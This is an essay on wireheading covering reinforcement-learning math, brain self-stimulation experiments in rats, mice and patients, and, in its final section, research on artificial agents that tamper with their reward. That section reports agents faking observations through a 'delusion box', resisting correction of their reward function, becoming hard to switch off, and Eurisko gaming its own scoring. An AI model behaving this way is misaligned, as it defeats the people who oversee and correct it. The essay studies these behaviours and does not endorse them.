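V is the learned value of an act, r is the reward that follows it, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, each experience moves V a tenth of the way from what Anna expected to what she got. If every meal at a new restaurant has r = 1, V rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first meal and to 0.19 after the second. Over many visits, it approaches 1 without passing it.

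Now suppose Anna finds a button that gives her a signal with r = 100. The first press takes the value of pressing from 0 to

0 + 0.1 × (100 − 0) = 10,

which is ten times what the meal could reach in a lifetime of visits. If she tends to choose whatever has the highest value, she will press it again. Suppose a friend then disconnects the button, so that r is 0. Each useless press removes a tenth of the remaining value, and she would need 22 of them before pressing was worth less to her than a good meal.

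The button could instead stimulate Anna's dopamine neurons directly. These neurons seem to signal the error (r − V) rather than the reward itself, so the button would set the error to 100 whatever she expected, and her expectations could never rise enough to cancel it.

| Times | Meal, r = 1 | Button that sets the reward to 100 | Button that sets the error to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
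| 2 | 0.19 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 65 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 99.5 | 500 |

Some researchers have proposed that addictive drugs work like the last column, though Dudhabhate and Costa note that this is much debated.

Until Anna presses the button, the value V of pressing it is 0, even if she has read the manual. A contributor to *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Numenta, argues that people work in much this way. You can know that direct stimulation of your brain would be hugely rewarding without craving it, because the part of the brain that learns values doesn't connect the act with a reward until you have tried it once. The contributor adds that the thought "I am going to feel really good" is already somewhat motivating. Under the rule, if vividly imagining the press counts as a reward of 5, the value of pressing rises to 0.5 before Anna has touched the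 button. That is still less than the value of a favourite restaurant, and her worries about neglecting her family might outweigh it. The argument comes from a forum post, not an experiment, but it follows from the rule.

The numbers are invented. A single press beats the best possible meal only if α × r is more than 1, so with α at 0.01, the first press would only tie. Real neurons can't fire 100 times as strongly for a button press as for a meal, and a faithful emulation would have the same limit until someone removed it.

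α is not fixed either. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone meant sugar water. Mice that heard the tone about once a minute needed 94 pairings on average to learn this. Those that heard it about every ten minutes needed only 8.8, so both groups took roughly an hour and a half. If uploads learned the same way, pressing the button a thousand times an hour would teach Anna no more per hour than pressing it six times. This would give her little protection, since six presses an hour may be enough. Burke and colleagues think their result counts against standard prediction-error models, and favour one in which the brain looks back after each reward for what came before it.

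### Wanting and liking

V in these examples determines what Anna does but doesn't measure how much she enjoys it. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, at first believed that dopamine produced pleasure, as did most people in his field in the 1980s. He tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Researchers can squirt a solution into a rat's mouth and count these reactions. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, this is a better test of enjoyment than how much a rat eats, because eating also requires motivation.

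*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments in which drugs that block dopamine didn't change rats' reactions to sweetness. The researchers then used a toxin to remove 98% to 99% of the dopamine from the nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring area. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they licked their lips at sugar as much as ever. They could even learn to dislike a taste they used to like. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they didn't seem to enjoy it more.

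Berridge distinguished wanting, the motivation to get something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. Dopamine is necessary for wanting but apparently not for liking.

However, lip-licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* (2012) points out that rats whose forebrain has been disconnected make the same facial expressions, as do babies born without most of their forebrain. It concludes that the forebrain isn't the only source of liking, but the expressions may instead be partly reflexes, which can happen without any pleasure.

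Studies of people help here because people can report what they feel. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even if they are too apathetic to seek out such things. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either, said that both were worthless, and insisted that they were pressing the buttons equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. This is a very clear case of wanting without liking, although both the dose and the desire were small.

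Pleasure seems to depend on a few small "hedonic hotspots". *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) lists several, including parts of the accumbens and the cortex. Injecting the right chemical, often an opioid, into one of them makes a rat react to sugar as if it tasted better. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes the liking circuit as small and fragile and the wanting circuit as large and robust, and suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

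Robinson and Berridge complain that prominent addiction researchers still write as though less dopamine meant less pleasure. But if wanting and liking are separate, Anna's button could give her an overwhelming desire to press it and hardly any enjoyment, and she might not notice the difference until she could no longer stop.

### Where the reward signal comes from

Neuroscientists know much more about how dopamine affects learning than about how the brain decides what to reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, complains of this gap in *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI* and has proposed a picture of the whole brain to fill it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of his work, divides the brain into what it calls a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

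Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up about 96% of the brain. It starts out knowing nothing and builds its model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution has largely fixed its wiring. It contains the reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. In Byrnes's view, every human desire comes from there, directly or indirectly, including the desire for justice.

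*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives several reasons for this view. One is that a learning program whose reward is always zero will act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. The rats and babies without a working forebrain also fit this view, since the rest of their brain could still tell sweet from bitter.

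Scientists most dispute the idea that the cortex starts out blank. According to Byrnes, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with him about it. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably disagree, because they think evolution has equipped the mind with specialised abilities from birth. Others compare the cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained. The argument about the program with zero reward shows that desires have to start somewhere, but if the cortex has innate content, some of them could start there rather than in the reward function.

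For scan-and-copy, the location of the reward circuitry hardly matters as long as the scan includes it. If a team copied Anna's cortex accurately but used a generic hypothalamus, the emulation would not have her appetites. Even with a copy of her own hypothalamus, it would need accurate signals from its simulated body, because hunger raises the value of food.

Location matters much more to someone who wants to edit the emulation. Byrnes says he doesn't know what reward function would make a person want revenge, or want to spend time with the popular crowd. An emulation would make every neuron visible, but researchers could also see every transistor in the 6502 chip and still couldn't explain how it worked. Long after Anna has been uploaded, researchers may therefore still be unable to edit carefully what she finds rewarding. Making her dopamine neurons fire would be far easier, because they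 would only need to know which neurons those were.

### What an upload could change

| What Anna changes | Example | Behaviour | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | A button makes her dopamine neurons fire | She presses it more and more | Strong desire, perhaps with little pleasure |
| Evaluating circuit | Running now produces the signal that chocolate used to | Little change at first, then she learns to seek out running | Running is more pleasant only if the change also reaches the pleasure circuits |
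| Learned values | She raises the value of going for a run from 0.2 to 10 | She runs at once, but the urge fades if running is no more rewarding than before | She wants to run and enjoys it no more than she used to |
| Pleasure circuits | The hotspots respond more strongly to food | She probably eats more | Food tastes better |
| Sensory input | She receives the taste of soup with no soup | She behaves as if she were eating, but stays hungry unless she also fakes the signals from her stomach | The same as real soup |

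No one has made any of these changes to an emulation, so the table's predictions are based on animal studies and the learning rule. The effects would also overlap. Opioids in a rat's accumbens make it lick its lips more but also eat voraciously, so changing pleasure may change wanting as well.

Changing learned values looks like the safest option for someone who wants to take up running, because experience will correct the new value if it turns out to be a mistake. An error-setting button seems riskier because experience makes things worse when it is used.

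### What counts as wireheading

Wireheading means triggering one's own reward signal directly, rather than through the events it normally tracks, so that the signal displaces other aims. *What is wireheading* traces the word to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire.

Wireheading requires both producing the reward signal directly and letting it displace the rest of life. If Anna gives herself one burst of dopamine whenever she finishes a difficult book and otherwise lives as before, she isn't wireheading. Nor is a compulsive gambler, even if gambling displaces everything else, because the reward signal still comes from bets and winnings. An upload eating virtual soup isn't wireheading either, since all its meals would be virtual and its evaluating circuit would respond to them as usual. Editing that circuit is a harder case. An upload that made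 running rewarding would still have to run, but if it made blinking the most rewarding thing in the world, it could trigger the reward almost as easily as by pressing a button.

Among things people already do, drug use comes closest to wireheading. Cocaine and amphetamine act fairly directly, by prolonging dopamine's effect on the neurons that receive it. But drugs also have many other effects, and users have to keep obtaining them. Most drug use also doesn't displace everything else. Robinson and Berridge report that 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem. In vulnerable people, they argue, repeated use makes the dopamine system overreact to anything associated with the drug, and this can last for years after the person stops. Wanting then grows even if liking declines. Someone in that state is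 close to wireheading, and a faithful emulation would have the same vulnerability.

Exploiting a badly specified task can look like wireheading, but it is different. A pupil whose teacher marks essays by length might pad them with nonsense. The marks still depend on the essays, and the fault lies in the marking scheme. Wireheading would be like breaking into the school's computer and changing the marks.

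*Wireheading Done Right* uses "wireheading" more loosely, for beings who have changed their "reward architecture" to be happy all the time. Raising one's general mood needn't change what one chooses to do. Suppose dinner with friends is worth 1 to Anna, a walk 0.5 and staring at a wall 0, and she adds 5 to all of them. She would then get 6, 5.5 and 5, and would still prefer dinner by the same margin. Her choices could change only if the extra 5 depended on something she did.

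## What happens when animals and patients can stimulate their own brains

Since the 1950s, researchers have given rats, mice and a small number of people something like Anna's button. Some rats pressed it thousands of times an hour, and a few starved. The results depended heavily on where the electrode was, how long the button was available and what else the animal could do, but popular accounts usually leave these details out.

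### The first self-stimulating rats

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University in Montreal. Olds, a psychologist by training, was new to brain surgery. According to Norgren (2015), *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, he aimed for the midbrain in his first rat but put the electrode much too far forward. He switched on the current from time to time as the rat wandered about a table top, and noticed that it kept returning to wherever this had happened. Olds wrote in 1956 that he could steer the rat to almost any spot by rewarding each step in the right direction (reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*).

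Milner then built a box with a lever, so that the rats could stimulate themselves. For the paper they published in 1954, the two men tested 15 rats, each with an electrode in one part of the brain. Each day the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, they divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted the intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, lists the results by site, including these:

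| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a press, lever working | Intervals with a press, lever off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area is a group of neurons just above the hypothalamus. Rats with an electrode there pressed steadily while the lever worked and soon stopped when it didn't. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, pressed less when the lever worked than when it didn't, so they probably disliked the stimulation. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, so this was a very rough map. The scoring also doesn't show how fast the rats pressed, since one press in 30 seconds counts the same as 50.

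*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a lever that delivered at most half a second of current to their brains per press. A rat whose lever did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because the lever was in the way when it looked out of the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode near the front of the brain, a rat might press 200 times an hour. At the back of the hypothalamus the rate was often about 5,000, and in one part of the midbrain it reached 7,000, or almost two presses a second.

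Rewarding sites were easy to find. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes scattered through the midbrain and forebrain, rats worked for stimulation at 36 of the sites and avoided it at 11. However, each electrode excited cells over a radius of at least half a millimetre, a long way in a rat's brain.

### Hunger and electrified floors

To measure how badly rats wanted the stimulation, Olds put a lever at each end of a box, with an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one end, then had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. He increased the shock to its feet until it refused to cross. Well-fed rats accepted far stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did for food. In another test, a hungry rat ran through a T-shaped maze with food at both ends and received stimulation halfway down the right arm. It always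 stopped there and never reached the food.

The best-known evidence of self-starvation comes from a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy. Their rats could eat for only one hour a day, by pressing a lever for food, and during that hour a second lever stimulated their brains. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved, while rats with septal electrodes still ate enough. In another experiment published that year, only rats with electrodes in a part of the hypothalamus that promotes eating preferred stimulation to food even after long food deprivation. Perhaps the stimulation imitated the signals a rat gets from eating, much as an upload could give itself the taste of food without eating.

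The one-hour limit was important too. In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer let rats stimulate themselves around the clock, with food and water always available. The rats pressed often, but they also ate, slept and maintained their weight for weeks, because hunger and tiredness eventually interrupted the pressing. An upload with write access might be able to turn off both, and would then lose two of the things that protected these rats.

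*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a very different experiment, in which rats received up to six weeks of constant stimulation to a fibre bundle that carries dopamine signals. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within three weeks and then began to rise. The researchers say this "unambiguously" refutes the idea that the stimulation is more powerful than the need to eat. It doesn't, because the rats received the stimulation whatever they did and never had to choose between it and a meal. The result does suggest that stimulation can leave an animal's appetite largely intact, and that the starving rats went without food because of how they spent their time.

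Whether a rat became satiated depended on where the electrode was placed. Olds describes a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus that pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours.

Rats don't always turn the current up as far as it will go. In 1959, Stein and Ray gave rats two levers that both delivered stimulation, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows two rats switching between the levers to keep the current within a fairly narrow range for hours. The rats may have preferred a moderate reward, but a stronger current also spreads further and can reach cells whose stimulation is unpleasant. Olds saw rats press more slowly at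 some sites and thought this was why. An upload could stimulate only the rewarding neurons, so it might not have the same reason to stop raising the current.

### Whether the rats enjoyed it

Pressing a lever shows how much a rat wants stimulation, which can differ from how much the rat likes it. Olds found that stimulation at some rewarding sites made rats eat more, by almost 50% in one case. This seemed odd at the time, because psychologists thought that rewards reduced drives such as hunger. It makes more sense if the electrode was producing desire. In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus in a way that made rats eat, and watched their faces as they tasted sugar. The rats didn't lick their lips more than usual, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust.

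The desire could also vanish quickly. When Olds disconnected the lever, his first lever-pressing rat tried it about seven times and went to sleep. A single free burst of current would start the rat pressing again. *Dopamine and Beyond* calls this the priming effect, in which recent stimulation makes an animal keener to get more.

But rats could still want the stimulation without a recent burst. Olds trained hungry rats to run through a maze for it and timed their first run each day, before they had received any that day. Their average time fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and 12 on the following days, so they evidently remembered what was at the end. Disconnecting an upload's button might therefore stop the pressing within minutes without removing the upload's desire to find another one.

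### Mice that control their own dopamine

An electrode excites many kinds of cell at once, so it can't show what dopamine does by itself. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, used light instead. They gave the dopamine neurons of mice a gene for a light-sensitive protein and implanted an optical fibre above them. Five seconds after a mouse pressed a lever, a laser made the neurons fire in 30 short bursts. The mice could earn up to 80 of these rewards in two hours, and with practice they took all 80 in less than an hour.

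In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013), mice did not become sated, but they did seem to aim for a certain amount of stimulation. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each reward, the mice changed how fast they pressed, as if to keep the rate of stimulation steady.

Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) found in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* that mice also gave up quickly when the laser stopped working. But when Pascoli's team returned trained mice to the lever after 30 days away, the mice pressed it many times, even though pressing now produced only the flashing light that used to accompany the laser.

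The team then paired every third reward with a half-second foot shock, strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar. Some mice cut their self-stimulation by more than 80%, while others cut it by less than 20%. Only one mouse fell in between. The two groups had worked equally hard for the laser before the shocks began, and they showed no difference in pain sensitivity in separate tests.

In a later experiment from the same laboratory in Geneva, about 60% of the mice kept seeking dopamine stimulation despite the shocks. In two experiments with cocaine, only 23% were resistant to punishment. Pascoli and colleagues reported 5 of 22 mice in 2015, and *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* later reported 8 of 35. The tasks differed, so the exact ratio between the stimulation and cocaine results doesn't mean much, but Anna's button would resemble the laser more than cocaine.

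All the mice in these experiments had the same genes, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), and the researchers didn't know why the mice responded so differently. One suggestion was that different life experiences had changed how their genes worked. *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) reports that persistent mice had stronger synapses between the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps weigh the consequences of a choice, and the dorsal striatum, which helps select actions. Strengthening these synapses made mice that had quit press compulsively, and weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

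The laser experiments on mice don't settle how compulsion develops in people. Lüscher's *The transition to compulsion in addiction* contrasts them with evidence from drug users and other animals. The mice seem to have too much activity in a circuit for goal-directed behavior, whereas the other evidence suggests that behavior becomes habitual as the prefrontal cortex loses control. Someone trying to repair a compulsive upload would need to know which of these was causing the compulsion.

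### Company and sweet water

The mice in these experiments could press the lever but had little else to do. When rats have an alternative, most turn down drugs. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes an experiment by Lenoir and colleagues in which rats had to choose between an injection of cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. About 94% preferred the sweet water. The rats had tried both many times, and the cocaine clearly affected them.

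In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a lever that delivered methamphetamine or heroin and one that opened a door to another rat. Even rats that had taken the drug heavily nearly always chose the companion. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes similar work from 2021 with cocaine, in which every rat chose company every time unless the researchers delayed the meeting considerably or punished the rat for choosing it. By contrast, *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* notes that isolation and bullying by other animals generally make rodents take more drugs.

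These are probably the most hopeful experiments for uploads, but they compared company with drugs, not with direct brain stimulation. Olds's hungry rat ignored food in favor of stimulation through an electrode. An injected drug also takes a little time to work, whereas a button in software could act at once. Company lost its appeal when the wait for it was long enough, so an upload might choose instant stimulation over seeing a friend days later.

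Company might not be a separate alternative to self-stimulation. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that rats would stimulate themselves to activate neurons that had responded to meeting young rats. An upload could presumably do this too, and get part of the reward of seeing friends without seeing them.

### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into psychiatric patients in 1950. In 1963 he described two men who could stimulate several parts of their own brains by pressing buttons. One had narcolepsy and used a button that stimulated his septal region to stay awake. He said it felt as if he were building up to an orgasm, and that he sometimes pressed frantically to reach it, but he never did. The other, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him feel he was about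 to remember something. He found this frustrating and got more pleasure from another site, but he kept pressing to try to recall the memory.

Heath's most notorious patient, a 24-year-old man known as B-19, pressed a septal button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. Heath reported that B-19 felt overwhelming euphoria. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have questioned this, because Heath's descriptions give little sign that B-19 found the stimulation intensely pleasant. It made him want to press again and feel sexually aroused, but this could have been mostly desire rather than pleasure.

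B-19 was gay, depressed and had considered suicide. Heath was using the electrodes to try to make him heterosexual, and paid a female sex worker to have sex with him in the laboratory while the team recorded his brain. Many of Heath's other patients had severe mental illnesses and could not realistically refuse. Some developed infections or seizures after the surgery, and some died. The psychologist Alan Baumeister reviewed the programme in 2000 and concluded that it had no scientific or clinical justification.

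The abuse also makes the evidence less reliable. Patients who depend on a doctor may tell him what he wants to hear, and Heath chose which remarks to publish. The report about the elusive memory is more believable than the ones about euphoria, because nobody had a theory that predicted it.

### The woman with the dial

The clearest human case of something close to wireheading came from pain treatment. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain. Surgeons had put an electrode in her thalamus, which relays sensations to the cortex, and she controlled the strength of the stimulation with a dial. She soon noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which grew stronger when she turned it up, though never to the point of orgasm.

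At her worst, the patient stimulated herself all day, stopped washing and neglected her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. She continued despite episodes when her heart raced. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

She reported pleasure, so this isn't a pure case of wanting without liking. But if she was pleading with people to take the device away, the pleasure can't have matched the compulsion. This is also a single case, in someone who was already ill and in pain, so we can't estimate from it how often this would happen to others.

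Electrodes can produce intense pleasure in people. Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen (2013), in *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, describe a patient with epilepsy in whom stimulation reproduced a feeling of orgasmic ecstasy. The case shows that such a site can exist, but it is little evidence of whether the patient would have stimulated it all day if given a button.

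### A request to be a little happier

Deep brain stimulation is now an ordinary treatment, usually for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. A battery-powered device sends pulses through permanent electrodes. Christen and Müller (2017), in *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation*, reported that more than 130,000 people had received the treatment. Many patients can adjust the stimulation with a handheld controller, within limits set by their doctors, and reports of compulsive use are rare.

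That is less reassuring than it sounds, because surgeons choose most sites for their effects on movement, the pulses are usually continuous instead of following a button press, and the limits rule out extreme settings. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* says that about two thirds of electrode contacts have no notable effect on mood. Stimulation meant to treat movement does sometimes affect mood, and Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) published a video of one case in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*.

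In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a 33-year-old German man who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. When his doctors tested different voltages, he reported feeling happier at higher ones, until the happiness was almost too much at the highest setting. They chose a middle setting that relieved his anxiety and left his mood normal. The next day he asked them to turn it up a little so that he would be happier over the next few weeks, but they refused.

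Unlike the woman with the dial, he wasn't stimulating himself or neglecting anything. His request sounds like an ordinary preference for feeling better, and it isn't obvious that granting it would have led to wireheading, because raising someone's mood all day doesn't reward any particular act. But he could only ask, because the doctors had the final say over the voltage. An upload with full write access could raise the setting itself and keep raising it.

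### How many people become dependent on drugs

There is much more human evidence on drugs than on electrodes, though drugs reach the reward system less directly. In 1994 James Anthony and colleagues used an American survey to estimate what share of people who had ever used a drug had become dependent on it. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a larger survey to estimate what share would become dependent over their lifetime.

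| Drug | Dependent by the time of the survey (1994) | Estimated lifetime share (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | Not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

Most users of drugs other than nicotine never become dependent. The dependence rates for cocaine are close to the 23% of mice that kept taking it despite shocks, but this is probably a coincidence, since a diagnosis in a person and a lever test in a mouse measure different things.

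These rates also depend on price, law, health and what other people think. A drug user may run out of money or have a terrible hangover, while an upload's button could be free and have no immediate side effects. Nicotine has the highest rate in the table even though its pleasure is fairly mild, perhaps partly because cigarettes are easy to get and a smoker takes hundreds of quick puffs a day. Smoking is a better model for Anna's button than occasional cocaine use. But nearly everyone who uploads will have heard of wireheading, and some people avoid heroin because they have heard how addictive it is.

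### Reaching any neuron, and undoing the effect

A surgeon has to choose a few places for electrodes and can't keep moving them, whereas an upload could stimulate any group of neurons and try a different group a minute later. The rarity of compulsive patients is therefore weak evidence about uploads, who could keep searching until they found a site like the one in Portenoy's patient. They might also find something better, such as a way to increase pleasure with hardly any craving. Existing electrodes are too crude for us to find out whether that is possible.

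An upload could also reverse the damage in a way no patient can. The Geneva laboratory made persistent mice less compulsive by identifying one set of synapses and using light to weaken them. An upload could save the strength of every synapse before stimulating itself and restore those strengths afterwards. This would also erase everything else it had learned in the meantime. To keep that learning, it would have to restore only the synapses behind the compulsion, which would require someone to identify them.

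An upload that could remove its own craving for stimulation would still have to want to. Portenoy's patient sometimes wanted to stop and handed over her stimulator, but the craving remained and she always asked for the device back. An upload in her position could remove the craving itself, provided it acted while it still wanted to stop.

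## Artificial agents that can alter their own reward

Whether someone with a stimulator wants to stop depends on what they are aiming at. Computer scientists have studied the same problem in artificial agents, whose aims they can write down exactly. The standard reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward r at each step and chooses the action with the highest expected total over the next m steps:

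r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(t + m)

This sum does not include the task itself. Suppose a camera sends a cleaning robot a reward of 1 whenever the floor looks clean. The robot could earn that reward by sweeping or by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent whose observations all first pass through a "delusion box". At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, which can replace any observation with any other. They considered four idealised agents, with unlimited computing power and enough experience to suspect that the box exists.

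| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of each observation | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum, at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged from its observations | Shows itself the observations that mean success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct guesses about its next observation | Replaces the world with a sequence it can predict |
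| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids using it constantly |

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because the box can only show it what the agent has already programmed it to show. The other three agents can get everything they seek through the box, without changing anything in the world.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be the probability that the box works and r̄ the average reward without it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most r̄ if the box works and 1 if it doesn't, or P × r̄ + (1 − P) overall. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

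P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it once it is two-thirds sure that the box works, and one that averages 0.9 will use it once it is about 91% sure, so a higher average reward only delays the choice. The real threshold would usually be lower, because the calculation assumes that trying a box that doesn't work earns nothing.

The goal-seeking agent will use the box at an even lower P. Success loses half its value with each step it takes, so if the real goal is ten steps away and the agent can fake reaching it in three, it will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

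Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward, so it can still see the world and reason about it. They also consider a world that can damage the agent's code. The agent with the box gets full reward for as long as its code is intact, so in a simple case it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, and it might be very hard to switch off.

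Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, pointed out that these arguments are not complete proofs and offered a way to avoid the result. Hibbard would apply an agent's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, to the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. In such a robot's model, taping a photograph over the camera would leave the dirt on the floor.

### Judging a change by present or future standards

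An agent that can edit its own code can also leave its observations alone and change the rule that scores them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether it makes this change depends on which rule it uses to judge the change.

In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its scoring rule with "return 1", which gives full marks whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent would win 60 of its next 100 games under the old rule, which gives a point per win. Under the new rule, it would have no reason to play well and would win 5.

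| How the agent judges the change | Keep the old rule | Switch to "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present rule, foreseeing that it would play worse | 60 | 5 | Refuses |
| By the rule it would have afterwards | 60 | 100 | Accepts |
| By its present rule, without foreseeing that it would play differently | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |

Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent that can change their own reward rule: hedonistic, realistic and ignorant. They proved that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to switch to a rule that returns 1, the maximum reward, whatever happens. A realistic agent makes only changes that leave its behaviour just as good when judged by its original rule. An ignorant agent might make disastrous changes to itself by accident.

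If a realistic agent's original rule was a mistake, the agent will resist anyone who tries to correct that rule. If its makers meant it to keep learning what to value, it may prefer to stop.

A realistic agent can also still use a delusion box. The proof covers changes to the scoring rule, and Everitt and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. If the agent's present rule is to count reported wins, fake reports score very well by that rule. Refusing to change your goals therefore protects you from wireheading only if your goals are about something other than the signal. (This paper uses "wireheading" only for tampering with the inputs. Other writers use it for changing the rule as well.)

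Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several designs in a small grid, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the reward function starts out the wrong way round. Visiting the user's square corrects it. Two other squares let the agent flip the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. The best strategy depends on the design:

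- An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives makes both rewards +1 and pushes everything in. With one diamond and two rocks, it gets 3 points a step, where the intended behaviour would earn 1.
- An agent that judges by its present function, and foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour, avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.
- An agent that judges by its present function, but plans as if that function will never change, has no reason either to avoid the user or to touch the other squares. It gets corrected and collects diamonds.
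- An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about what the user wants goes to the user first, provided it trusts them.

These results depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that nobody else can see the agent's reward function. If others could see it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had earlier made an informal case for the realistic agent in *The basic AI drives* (2008), where he argued that almost all goal-directed systems will protect their utility functions from modification and the way they measure utility from corruption. His example is a chess machine that aims to win as many games as possible and records its wins in a counter. The machine could increase the counter directly, but its model of the world predicts that a version of itself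 that did so would win no more games and would waste time it could have spent playing, so it works to prevent the change.

By the same reasoning, the machine would resist being made to enjoy draughts as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, allows some exceptions. A system facing destruction might accept a change that preserved some of its goals, and a very poor system might accept a marketer's payment to alter its goals.

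The argument works if the machine's goal is to win games and its model represents winning correctly. A designer could stipulate both, but an agent that learned its goals from rewards might have the counter as its goal instead.

### Yampolskiy's counterfeit utility

Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, doubts that intelligence will keep machines from wireheading. He compares wireheading to forging money, which gives the forger the token of value without producing anything valuable. Something similar had already happened in Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s that could revise its own rules for making discoveries. One rule earned a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of those that had proposed them. Lenat responded by keeping the scoring code where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

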